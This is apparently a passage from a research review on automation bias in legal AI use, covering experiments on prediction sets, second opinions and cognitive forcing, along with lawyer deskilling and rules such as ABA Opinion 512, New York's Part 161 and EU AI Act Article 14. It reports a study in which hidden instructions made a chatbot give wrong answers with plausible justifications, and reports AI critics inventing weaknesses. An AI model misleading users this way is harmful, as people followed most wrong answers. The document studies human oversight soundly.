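| Distorted, hard, with smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Distorted, hard, with larger sets | 91 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

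On the easy distorted images, the model's top answer was always right, and people did best when they saw only that answer. Seeing alternatives led some of them away from it. On the hard ones, the top answer was nearly always wrong, and people did better with prediction sets. By these figures, prediction sets beat a single answer on distorted images only if more than about a third of the images are hard. In ordinary work, easy questions usually outnumber hard ones, so the share of hard questions may not be that high.

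The displays differed in more than the number of options. Those with one or ten answers showed the model's confidence in each answer, while the prediction sets only listed answers in order of confidence. Zhang and colleagues think the confidence figures may have helped people find the right answer on the easy distorted images.

The two rows for hard distorted images also show the effect of wrong advice. On the images with smaller sets, people scored 23.6% unaided and 16.9% when shown one answer, which was always wrong. On the images with larger sets, people scored 52.2% unaided, 40.9% with one answer, and 30.1% with a list of ten, because the list contained the right answer for only two of the ten images. A list that usually omits the right answer can therefore do more harm than a single wrong answer. The prediction set contained the right answer for nine of these ten images, but people who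 saw it were no more accurate than people with no AI.

### Staying inside the list

People's use of the search tools may explain why the list of ten was so harmful. Among those who saw one answer, 60% explored the full network of labels for a better match, compared with about 23% of those who saw ten answers and 28% of those who saw a prediction set. On the undistorted images, about 95% of people with ten answers and 90% of those with a prediction set took all their answers from the display, compared with 39% of people with one answer. A single answer that looks wrong gives people an obvious reason to search, whereas a list may seem to cover the possibilities.

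A list of options may make lawyers less likely to write their own. That would be a problem for the proposal that lawyers should choose an option or write another, because that freedom is useful only if they sometimes use it.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested what happens when people must choose from the options a model gives them, called a prediction set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 online workers, who sorted blurry or noisy images into 16 categories. One version of the software restricted people to the prediction set. Another had an "Other" button that let them choose any category. The model alone was right 84.8% of the time and people alone 76.0%.

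People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose an answer outside it, at every error rate that gave competitive results. Leaving the set can help when it omits the right answer, but it can also lead people to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the set contains the right answer to 95 questions out of 100, and people who must choose from it answer 88 correctly. If people who can leave the set find the right answer to two of the other five questions, but replace a right answer from the set with a wrong one on four questions, their score falls to 86.

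The data fit this explanation. With the "Other" button, people found a right answer missing from the list less often than they failed to choose one that was on it. Some of those failures would also have happened in the confined version, where people could still pick a wrong answer, but the overall accuracy of the two versions also fits the explanation.

Requiring people to choose from a list can cause mistakes that average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose a person would answer 76 questions out of 100 correctly alone and 90 with a compulsory list. The list might have corrected 18 mistakes but caused four new ones by leaving out correct answers that the person would have given. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They developed a way to keep its frequency below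 a chosen limit, and in data from two human studies they found a trade-off between limiting this harm and improving accuracy. Their method depends on an assumption about how people would have answered with a different list, which no experiment can fully check.

A law firm could hardly adopt the compulsory version for advice to clients, because a lawyer who knows that every option is wrong has to be able to reject them all. Better results on average would not help a client who lost a case because the software left out the right argument. The proposal for legal AI therefore resembles the version with the "Other" button, which did worse.

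### A second opinion that disagrees

Another way to give people alternatives is to add advice from a second source. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked online workers whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model classified 20 reviews, 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the answers of an earlier worker who had judged the reviews independently. Depending on the group, these second opinions agreed with the AI about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time.

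People who saw second opinions followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but also when it was right. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer in the two groups where the second opinion disagreed more often. In the group with the most disagreement, they were also more confident in their correct answers.

A statistical model of the results shows that participants were poor at telling good disagreement from bad. For a typical participant and review in the group whose second opinions usually matched the AI, a dissenting second opinion lowered the chance of following the AI from about 87% to 67% when the AI was right, a drop of 20 points. When the AI was wrong, the chance fell from about 79% to 55%, a drop of 24 points.

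The value of a second opinion then depends mostly on how often it is right. On these figures, it must be right more than about 71% of the time to improve accuracy with this AI, assuming that its mistakes are independent of the AI's and that agreement between the two has no effect. A less accurate adviser would disagree with the AI too often when the AI is right.

In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. This made little difference to how they used that opinion. Two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the first AI's verdict. Asking a second chatbot may therefore make a lawyer more cautious but no more accurate.

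In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw the second opinion only if they clicked a button. People who had the button still relied less on both wrong and right advice, but their decisions no longer took extra time. Among those who used the button at least once, over-reliance fell without a matching rise in under-reliance, but only where the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. This evidence is promising but weak. The researchers compared these users with similar people who had no button, but people who ask for a second opinion may still differ from those who don't.

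A serious limitation of all three experiments is that most participants must have skimmed the reviews and relied heavily on the verdicts beside them. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, so reading all 20 would take more than 20 minutes at an ordinary pace. The median participant in the first experiment finished in 176 seconds, less than nine seconds per review, and participants in the other two were nearly as quick. A lawyer in a great hurry might work the same way, but the results are weak evidence of how someone would decide after reading the source and weighing two opinions about it.

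### Several replies that contradict one another

Chatbot replies are harder to compare than verdicts, because a passage can be right on one point and wrong on the next. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) examined how people extract accurate information from several AI replies that contain errors and contradict one another. A contradiction can be useful. If one reply gives a contract's notice period as 14 days and another as 28, the reader has a specific reason to check the contract, which neither reply alone would have provided.

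*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) reports that showing several replies at once had no significant effect on how trustworthy, reliable or humanlike people considered the system. Some participants checked whether the replies were consistent. Others took disagreement as a sign that the model had broad knowledge, especially when they had asked for advice rather than facts.

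That reaction is reasonable when someone asks how to approach a negotiation, because several approaches may be sensible, but it is a mistake when someone asks how long the notice period is. The study measured opinions of the system, not the accuracy of decisions, so it can't show how often people make that mistake.

### When no list can be complete

Prediction sets need a fixed list of candidates, past cases with known answers, and new cases that resemble the old ones. Some legal work meets these conditions, such as sorting clauses by type, as in the example, or picking out names and dates in a contract. Cresswell and colleagues mention that financial firms already employ people to extract such details from legal documents, sometimes with a model's suggestions. Even for this work, the guarantee can fail when the law changes. For example, a tool that lists possible limitation periods would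 lose its stated accuracy when a legislature replaced them.

Drafting doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody can list every possible clause or argument. A language model can write five candidates and a program can score them, but the method can't compensate if the model leaves out a good clause. The method also needs past cases in which somebody has established the right clause, and two competent lawyers may reasonably prefer different ones. If a vendor claimed that a legal tool's options had a 90% chance of including "the right clause", nobody could verify it.

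People's tendency to choose only from the options listed could carry over to drafting. A lawyer who sees three liability caps might be less likely than one who sees a single unsuitable clause to ask whether the client should accept a cap at all. This is a guess, because image labelling is very different from contract drafting, and an experienced lawyer knows of possibilities that an online worker does not. But it suggests that a drafting tool should make missing options easy to find, for example by including "no cap" whenever that is realistic.

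The experiments also give some support to varying the number of options. Alternatives helped most when the first answer was probably wrong and the list probably contained the right one, and they were unhelpful or harmful when the first answer was right. A prediction set adjusts its length automatically. As the model improves, more of its lists shrink to one answer, and a model whose first answer is right 95% of the time could meet a target of including the right answer 90% of the time without ever listing a second. Better AI therefore weakens the case for options on questions with a right answer, as the earlier break-even arithmetic also suggests.

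These experiments do not settle what to do about choices that depend on the client's aims. In them, an alternative helped only if it was the right answer and the first one was wrong. Counting right answers cannot measure whether options help a lawyer choose between clauses that are all legally sound, like the three liability caps. The mixed results for image labels and film reviews are therefore weak evidence for or against offering options in drafting.

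## Measures that make people think before they accept an AI answer

Offering alternatives is one way to make a lawyer stop and think. Other measures keep the AI's single answer but change what a person has to do, or what they see and learn, before accepting it. All of them take time, and researchers have tested them mostly on laypeople.

### How often people follow a wrong chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles for which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A chat window beside each puzzle let people consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong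 answer to the others, always with a short justification.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no chatbot. The rest opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to help their own thinking. But the experiment didn't record how people reached their answers, so those who worked through a puzzle, arrived at the tempting answer and then found that the chatbot agreed would also count as having surrendered.

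The harm is clearer in comparison with people who had no chatbot, who got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong answers left them 14.3 percentage points worse off than having no chatbot. If the wrong answers affected only the 52.8% who opened the chat, they lowered those people's accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So roughly a third of the people who followed a wrong answer would otherwise have been right.

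The chatbot also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Those with it were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, but their overall accuracy was only about five points higher. In a second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not reliably change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

### Rewards and immediate feedback

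The third experiment took place online with 450 people. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When people in this group opened the chat, they overrode 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

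They still followed most of the wrong answers. They got 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it. They also rejected 7.8% of its right answers. By the earlier formula for joint accuracy, people who behaved like this would score about 65% with a chatbot that is right half the time, well above the 50% they would get by accepting every answer. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would score about 87%, slightly below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer, though they might reject fewer right answers if they knew the tool was that good.

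The experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the feedback. This matters for law because court sanctions give lawyers a reason to be accurate but no prompt feedback on which of their answers are wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that feedback matters. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. With feedback after each conversation, people came to follow the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the always-right chatbot 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

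The questions were hard for these participants, so they had little basis for noticing that the chatbot was wrong. In a trial run, students got 47% of the questions right, when guessing would have given 50%. A lawyer in a familiar field would notice more errors. In a further experiment, people followed chatbots more often than they followed other participants (83% against 65%), perhaps because the chatbots argued better.

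Legal work seldom provides this kind of feedback. Even when there is a judgment, it gives one result for a memo that may have made 20 separate claims about the law, and whether the client wins doesn't reliably show whether the memo was right. A firm could create its own feedback by giving lawyers practice memos with known errors and telling them the same day which errors they missed. Nobody seems to have tested this with lawyers, and it would help only with the kinds of error the firm included.

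### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing adds a step to an interface that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, such as recording their own answer first. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions. In the first, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their decision. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

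The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested what to change and why. Two other versions of the software showed the suggestion immediately.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
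| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing step undid nearly half of the harm from wrong suggestions but did not improve accuracy over all the questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing step chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Under-reliance therefore rose as over-reliance fell. The three versions of the forcing step did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that writing down an answer works better than waiting half a minute.

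The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and the replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance, although both groups became better at identifying the ingredient. Lawyers may well score higher than average on this trait, but a lawyer finishing a memo at midnight may not make the effort.

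Users rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them a little less, but not significantly so. A firm that chooses a version by asking its lawyers which they prefer may therefore pick the one that protects them least from automation bias.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea on a task closer to law. It asked 150 laypeople in Spain to judge whether defendants in three criminal cases were guilty. In each case, all the witness statements supported one verdict. A supposed AI system also gave a verdict, which contradicted the statements in the last case. In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

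But the people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong verdict too, and could confirm or change their own judgment. After that, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the AI's verdict first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many who had judged first had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Few adopted the AI's verdict, so most of those who went wrong must have chosen the middle option, a medium probability of guilt.

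Asking a lawyer for a first answer may therefore achieve little if the lawyer can abandon it unnoticed. Software could keep the first answer on the screen and ask the lawyer to explain any change, or show both versions to a supervisor, but Agudo and colleagues tested neither. Experts may also stick too firmly to a first answer. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who had judged an image first used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

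Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which none of three forcing steps reduced the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments about violence. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, cites work suggesting that forcing steps can worsen automation bias, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings.

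### Questions about the AI's plan

A lawyer who asks for a draft often has no answer to write down first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead asked people questions about the AI's plan for a piece of writing. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five workplace tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

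People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered the "what if" questions. They did not do significantly better than people who answered no questions, although the abstract gives the impression that they did. A further statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants, seems to show that looking for assumptions made people less accurate. That model also reverses the study's finding about which tasks were harder, so a coding mistake is possible.

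Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group that answered them had the highest rate of over-reliance. Lawyers could ask what a draft takes for granted, for example that the client signed the latest version of the contract, but the experiment only weakly supports this suggestion.

### Evidence without a verdict

Miller's evaluative AI goes further than a forcing step, because it shows evidence for and against the possible answers and might not recommend any of them. Le and colleagues tested it by asking people online whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, a second group saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price bands.

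The software calculated how strongly each fact supported a price band with this formula:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact in this band ÷ probability of the fact in the other bands)

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace and 20% of the others do. The weight is log 3, which is positive, so a fireplace is evidence for a high price. If the percentages were reversed, the weight would be negative and a fireplace would be evidence against one. The software treats the facts as independent, so it can add up their weights for each price band.

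People who saw the evidence for every band made better decisions than either of the other groups, by a measure that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones. They over-relied on the AI less than people who saw its prediction, but under-relied on it slightly more. Their decisions did not take longer, according to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), a later paper that describes this experiment. That paper also tests a version in which the evidence appears only on request. That version would save reading time, but a lawyer who feels sure of the answer might never ask for the evidence.

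House prices suit this method unusually well because thousands of past sales provide the data to calculate the weights. Nobody has comparable data on how often a particular contract term appears in clauses that courts later enforce. A language model can write arguments for and against enforcing a clause, but it can't give them weights of this kind, so the lawyer must decide how much each argument counts.

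### Explanations that a reader can check

Most legal AI already gives reasons for its answers, but these often make it harder for a lawyer to find mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom study each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent. In their experiment, people who saw suggestions immediately, along with reasons for them, still followed most of the wrong suggestions. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. A model's stated reasons also may not be the ones that produced its answer, which Worledge and colleagues give as a reason for having their default-judgment assistant quote the court file.

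Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. These appear to be the experiments that Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023. Worledge and colleagues decided to include quotes because of research by Fok and Weld (2024) and Kim and colleagues (2025), which is consistent with this finding.

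An explanation can therefore help a lawyer check only some claims in a legal memo. If the memo says a contract requires 30 days' notice and quotes the clause, a lawyer can check that in a minute, but a quotation can't prove that no appeal court has considered a point. Better explanations should reduce errors of commission more than errors of omission.

Seeing an AI answer may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. In legal research, "I found no authority on this point" is sometimes the right answer, and a tool that always gives an answer could make it harder for a junior lawyer to say so.

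### AI as a critic

Some lawyers write a draft themselves and then ask AI to attack it. This way they don't start from the AI's answer, and the AI may reveal weaknesses that an opponent would find. The Australian lawyer Guttenbeil works this way, but complains in *Hallucinated scepticism* (2026) that the AI almost always invents weaknesses instead of finding real ones. Guttenbeil considers this a hazard for non-experts, who may not see that the criticism is empty.

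This is one lawyer's experience, without a count of good and bad objections, but there is a reason to expect the problem. A tool that raises five objections to every document will raise at least one false objection to a poor memo with four real weaknesses, and at least four to a good memo with only one. Its objections therefore become less reliable as the lawyer's work improves, unless it can report that it found nothing.

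A small test in software security shows something similar. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had a language model look for vulnerabilities in code and then reconsider its verdicts in light of possible concerns. The model changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes were false alarms about code that programmers had already fixed. In the main study, when the model had been falsely assured that the code was safe, making it check each claim against the code in a separate step improved its accuracy by 12 percentage points. The gain was smaller for a second model and could have been due to chance.

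These experiments tested models, not lawyers, but they suggest a better way to use an AI critic. Asking "does this paragraph of the judgment support this sentence?" gives the AI a specific question and the lawyer a passage to read. A general request to find fault with a memo can lead the AI to produce objections even when the memo is sound.

### Losing skills, or never acquiring them

All these measures assume that people can recognise a good answer once they stop to think. Deskilling would weaken that assumption. Much of the current concern about deskilling comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which examined whether doctors at several medical centres lost skill at colonoscopy after exposure to AI. Shaw and Nave cite it as evidence that relying on AI can erode doctors' unaided performance, but the study was observational, so other changes during the same period could explain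 part of any decline.

Cline's *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* cites a 2010 study that linked pilots' manual flying performance to recent hands-on practice rather than to total career hours. American aviation regulators have issued guidance encouraging opportunities for manual flying. If skill in legal research also depends on recent practice, even an experienced partner could lose it by leaving all research to AI, but occasional practice might be enough to maintain it.

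Cline, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, is more concerned about juniors who never acquire the skill. Cline's paper is an argument and reports no measurements. It describes three ways juniors learn, and AI can remove some of the practice from each. Juniors make typical mistakes when they draft, and a senior lawyer corrects them. They build a mental map of how the authorities relate by following citations from case to case. They learn how much confidence a legal position deserves by predicting results and sometimes being wrong.

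The argument about drafting is the most persuasive. A junior who only reviews AI drafts may never learn to review them well, and Bainbridge had a similar worry about the next generation of plant operators. Cline adds that the loss of skill could be hard to see, because AI improves the weakest lawyers' work the most and so hides what they can't do alone.

Cline goes further and claims that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft, but the evidence does not establish this. In the Minnesota trial, students who had used AI for a first memo did no worse on a closed-book test, although the trial covered a few hours and Cline is writing about years. Juniors have also rarely started from a blank page, and one who copies an old contract may learn as little as one who edits an AI draft.

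A stronger test of deskilling would follow two groups of new lawyers for several years, one using AI from the start and the other only after completing a first draft. Each year, both groups would research a problem without AI. Until someone runs such a test, deskilling remains a plausible risk for lawyers, with some supporting evidence from other professions. This risk gives firms a second reason to ask juniors for their own answers first, since juniors get some practice even if the AI's answer is right.

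### The measures applied to a research memo

Suppose a partner asks a junior whether a client can end a distribution agreement because the distributor has missed its sales targets two years running. The memo would take four hours without AI. With AI, the junior could generate a draft, read it through and tidy it up in one hour. (These times, and those in the table, are assumptions and not measurements.)

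| Step | When | Minutes | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a provisional answer and the facts it depends on | Before opening the AI tool | 10 | Have a view to compare with the AI's |
| Search a case-law database without AI | Before asking for a draft | 25 | Find what the AI might leave out, and practise research |
| Ask the AI for authorities for and against ending the agreement, with no conclusion | Before asking for a draft | 20 | Consider both answers |
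| Open the six authorities the draft relies on and read the cited passages | After the draft | 30 | Catch invented or misdescribed cases |
| Ask the AI to test three specific claims, and check its objections | After the draft | 15 | Find weak reasoning |
| Compare the final answer with the provisional one and explain any change | Before sending the memo | 5 | Avoid dropping a right answer without noticing |

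The six steps add 105 minutes. If the partner then spends ten minutes telling the junior what was wrong with the memo, the total comes to 175 minutes, compared with 240 without AI. The firm saves 65 minutes instead of 180, so the checks use up nearly two-thirds of the time AI saved. Staff at the Los Angeles court, who have about four minutes for each case, could not do even the first step as described.

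The more a mistake would cost, the more time it is worth spending to prevent it. If the junior's time costs £3 a minute, the 25-minute database search costs £75. It pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a £10,000 mistake by at least 0.75 percentage points. No experiment has measured that reduction for legal memos, so a firm would have to estimate it, perhaps by recording how often the search finds an authority that the AI missed.

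A junior with less time should probably drop the AI's criticism first, because the evidence for it is the weakest. The junior could also drop the list of authorities on both sides if the question has a settled answer. The junior should still read the cited passages, since the Pinsent Masons associate would have discovered the false rule by opening the real one. The database search is the only check for missing authorities that doesn't rely on the AI. It is also the easiest step to skip, because the finished memo doesn't show whether the junior did it.

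## What professional rules and the EU AI Act require of the person checking

Lawyers have legal and professional duties to check what AI produces. In the United States and England, these duties fall on the lawyer who uses the tool. The European Union's AI Act also requires the makers of some AI systems to help the people overseeing those systems stay aware of automation bias.

### The American Bar Association's opinion

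The American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in 2024. The association is a voluntary body, and most states have adapted its model ethics rules. The opinion is advisory, but Williams treats it as the national baseline. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and may draw on other people's expertise to do so. How much they must check depends on the tool and the specific task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

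The opinion doesn't specify how much testing is enough, and a few good results are little evidence that a tool is reliable. A tool that makes a serious error in 10% of tasks still has a 12% chance of completing 20 test tasks without one (0.9<sup>20</sup>). To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a lawyer would need about 300 tasks in a row without an error, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 5%. Results from one kind of task also may not apply to another. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from long ones.

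### New York's Part 161

The New York State Unified Court System adopted a rule on AI, Part 161, in its *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). The rule took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers civil and criminal cases. Under this policy, courts should not ban the use of AI to prepare court papers or require people to disclose it, because existing duties already apply to every paper.

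An appendix contains a model rule that judges may adopt. It requires anyone who uses AI for a court paper to review the paper carefully and check for themselves that none of the cases, statutes or other content is invented. By signing the paper, they certify that they have done so. A notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026) describes careful review as a requirement of Part 161, but the order requires it only where a judge has adopted the model rule. Elsewhere, an older rule still applies, under which the signer certifies that the paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument.

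Some judges ask for more. Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in New York, requires lawyers to disclose generative AI use and certify that they have independently checked the result, according to a tracker by the law firm Ropes & Gray. *New York's Part 161*, published on Mondaq, warns lawyers that requirements vary significantly from judge to judge.

The New York State Unified Court System's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which drafted Part 161, explained its reasons in its *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). It thought the model rule would be useful mainly for making people aware that AI invents things. It did not expect lawyers to misunderstand their duty to check or consciously avoid it. Such a rule might have helped Poulton, the Pinsent Masons solicitor who had not heard of hallucinations, but probably not the associate, who had received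 five warnings.

### English courts

Under the leading English authority, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation, before using them in their work. This duty covers advice to clients as well as court papers, so it is broader than New York's model rule. It also applies to lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research, though a lawyer who doesn't know that the colleague used AI may not realise that it applies.

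The court also told the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands and follows these duties. In future misconduct hearings, the court may ask what measures they took. This could matter more than another reminder to individual lawyers, because firms control workloads and supervision.

The English judiciary has its own guidance on AI, which the court considered equally relevant to lawyers. The April 2025 version advises against using AI to find new information that the user cannot verify independently, but accepts that it may be useful as a reminder of "material you would recognise as correct". Keeping to familiar material gives some protection against errors of omission, since a lawyer who knows a field well may notice that a leading case is missing. Hogan Lovells' *Civil Justice Council consults on new rules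 governing the use of AI* reports that the judiciary updated the guidance in October 2025 and that lawyers remain fully responsible for what they put before a court.

In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body on the civil courts, recommended keeping this approach, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in documents that name the lawyer responsible. The council also wants a practice direction, which is a set of instructions that supplements the court rules, but none exists yet.

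The council was stricter about witnesses of fact, who would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. The council wants the evidence to stay in the witness's own words, which implies that an AI draft could change what a witness says. Its solution is to keep AI out of the substance rather than offer the witness several drafts.

### Duties without error rates

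Williams analysed New York's rules, ethics opinions and training materials on AI and found that they consistently call for lawyers to understand the tool, check its output to a degree that suits the tool and task, and review the result before filing. To judge how much checking is needed, a lawyer has to know how often the tool makes each kind of error on that task, how much harm the error does and how likely a reviewer is to notice it. The rules don't give these figures. The few published studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how easily people detect them.

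Courts and bar associations respond to the missing evidence with procedures such as written policies, training and small private trials. Williams argues that these cannot replace the evidence. For example, Opinion 512 lets lawyers consult experts, but the experts would need the same evidence. A state bar report directs each legal aid organisation to determine its own error rates, although these organisations have little money or time for testing.

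Williams's claim that no such evidence exists outside electronic document review is perhaps slightly too strong, because the Los Angeles experiment on default judgments measured both the tool's errors and how well students caught them. But the experiment covered only one tool and one kind of case, and lawyers use AI for hundreds of other tasks.

A reviewer also cannot find an omission by reading the draft. Under New York's model rule, the signer certifies only that nothing in the paper is invented, so a brief that leaves out a controlling appeal decision could still satisfy the rule. Other duties only partly cover omissions. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases "of which the lawyer is aware", so a solicitor who never learned of a case because the AI left it out would not breach that duty. The general duty of competence would still apply, but applying it would require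 deciding how much independent research a competent lawyer would have done.

Checking software doesn't solve this problem either. Williams describes a test in which Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson inserted errors into the citations in legal briefs. The program that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The programs reliably found nonexistent cases but not misrepresentations of real ones. They are therefore most useful for checking that cited cases exist, which New York's model rule already covers.

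### The case for personal responsibility

Rule-makers can reply that personal responsibility is enforceable now, without more research. A court can establish whether a cited case exists and who signed the brief without knowing which tool the lawyer used or how often it fails. The duty also stays the same when the tools change. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the consultation that preceded its final report, notes that AI's capabilities "are changing rapidly". The New York City Bar Association kept its 2024 advice general for the same reason, according to Williams. A rule that based the amount of checking on 2024 error rates would already be out of date.

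This is a strong argument for holding lawyers responsible for invented citations, but a weaker one for misdescribed or missing authorities, which courts find harder to detect. The New York judge Gerald Lebovits writes in the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* that questions remain about how courts will enforce existing ethical duties. Enforcement also comes after the mistake, and the threat of it may not make people more careful. In the cockpit experiment, telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference.

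Rapid change is a reason to repeat tests rather than skip them. Williams wants test results to identify the tool's version, and testers to rerun the tests when the tool or the law changes. Williams also cites a proposal for a test that reruns every quarter. A court system or university could publish the error rates lawyers need, while lawyers remained fully responsible.

### Which systems the EU's duty covers

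Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers (the makers of high-risk systems) to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

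Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on the administration of justice covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

| Intended use | Normally high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Helping a judge research the law or decide a case | Yes |
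| Helping an arbitrator reach a binding decision | Yes |
| Helping police assess the risk that someone will reoffend | Yes, and the Act bans tools that do this solely by profiling |
| Removing names from judgments before publication | No |
| Helping a law firm research a point or draft a brief or contract | No |

A private lawyer's tool normally falls outside the entry because a law firm is not a judicial authority. Even if Pinsent Masons had been writing to a French court, Article 14 would not have applied to its research tool.

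Providers may also decide for themselves that a system on the list poses no significant risk. One permitted reason is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can still over-rely on a system meant only to support them. The Spanish experiment on criminal verdicts supports their objection, because many people who had reached the right verdict abandoned it after seeing the AI's wrong one.

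None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The duties for courts' AI systems, which fall under Annex III, will start 16 months later than planned.

### Whether awareness is enough

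Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat Article 14(4)(b) as a duty to put a notice about automation bias in the instructions. They question whether awareness is an adequate remedy, though they do not claim it is useless. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they argue that providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias. The flight experiments support their doubts, because teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

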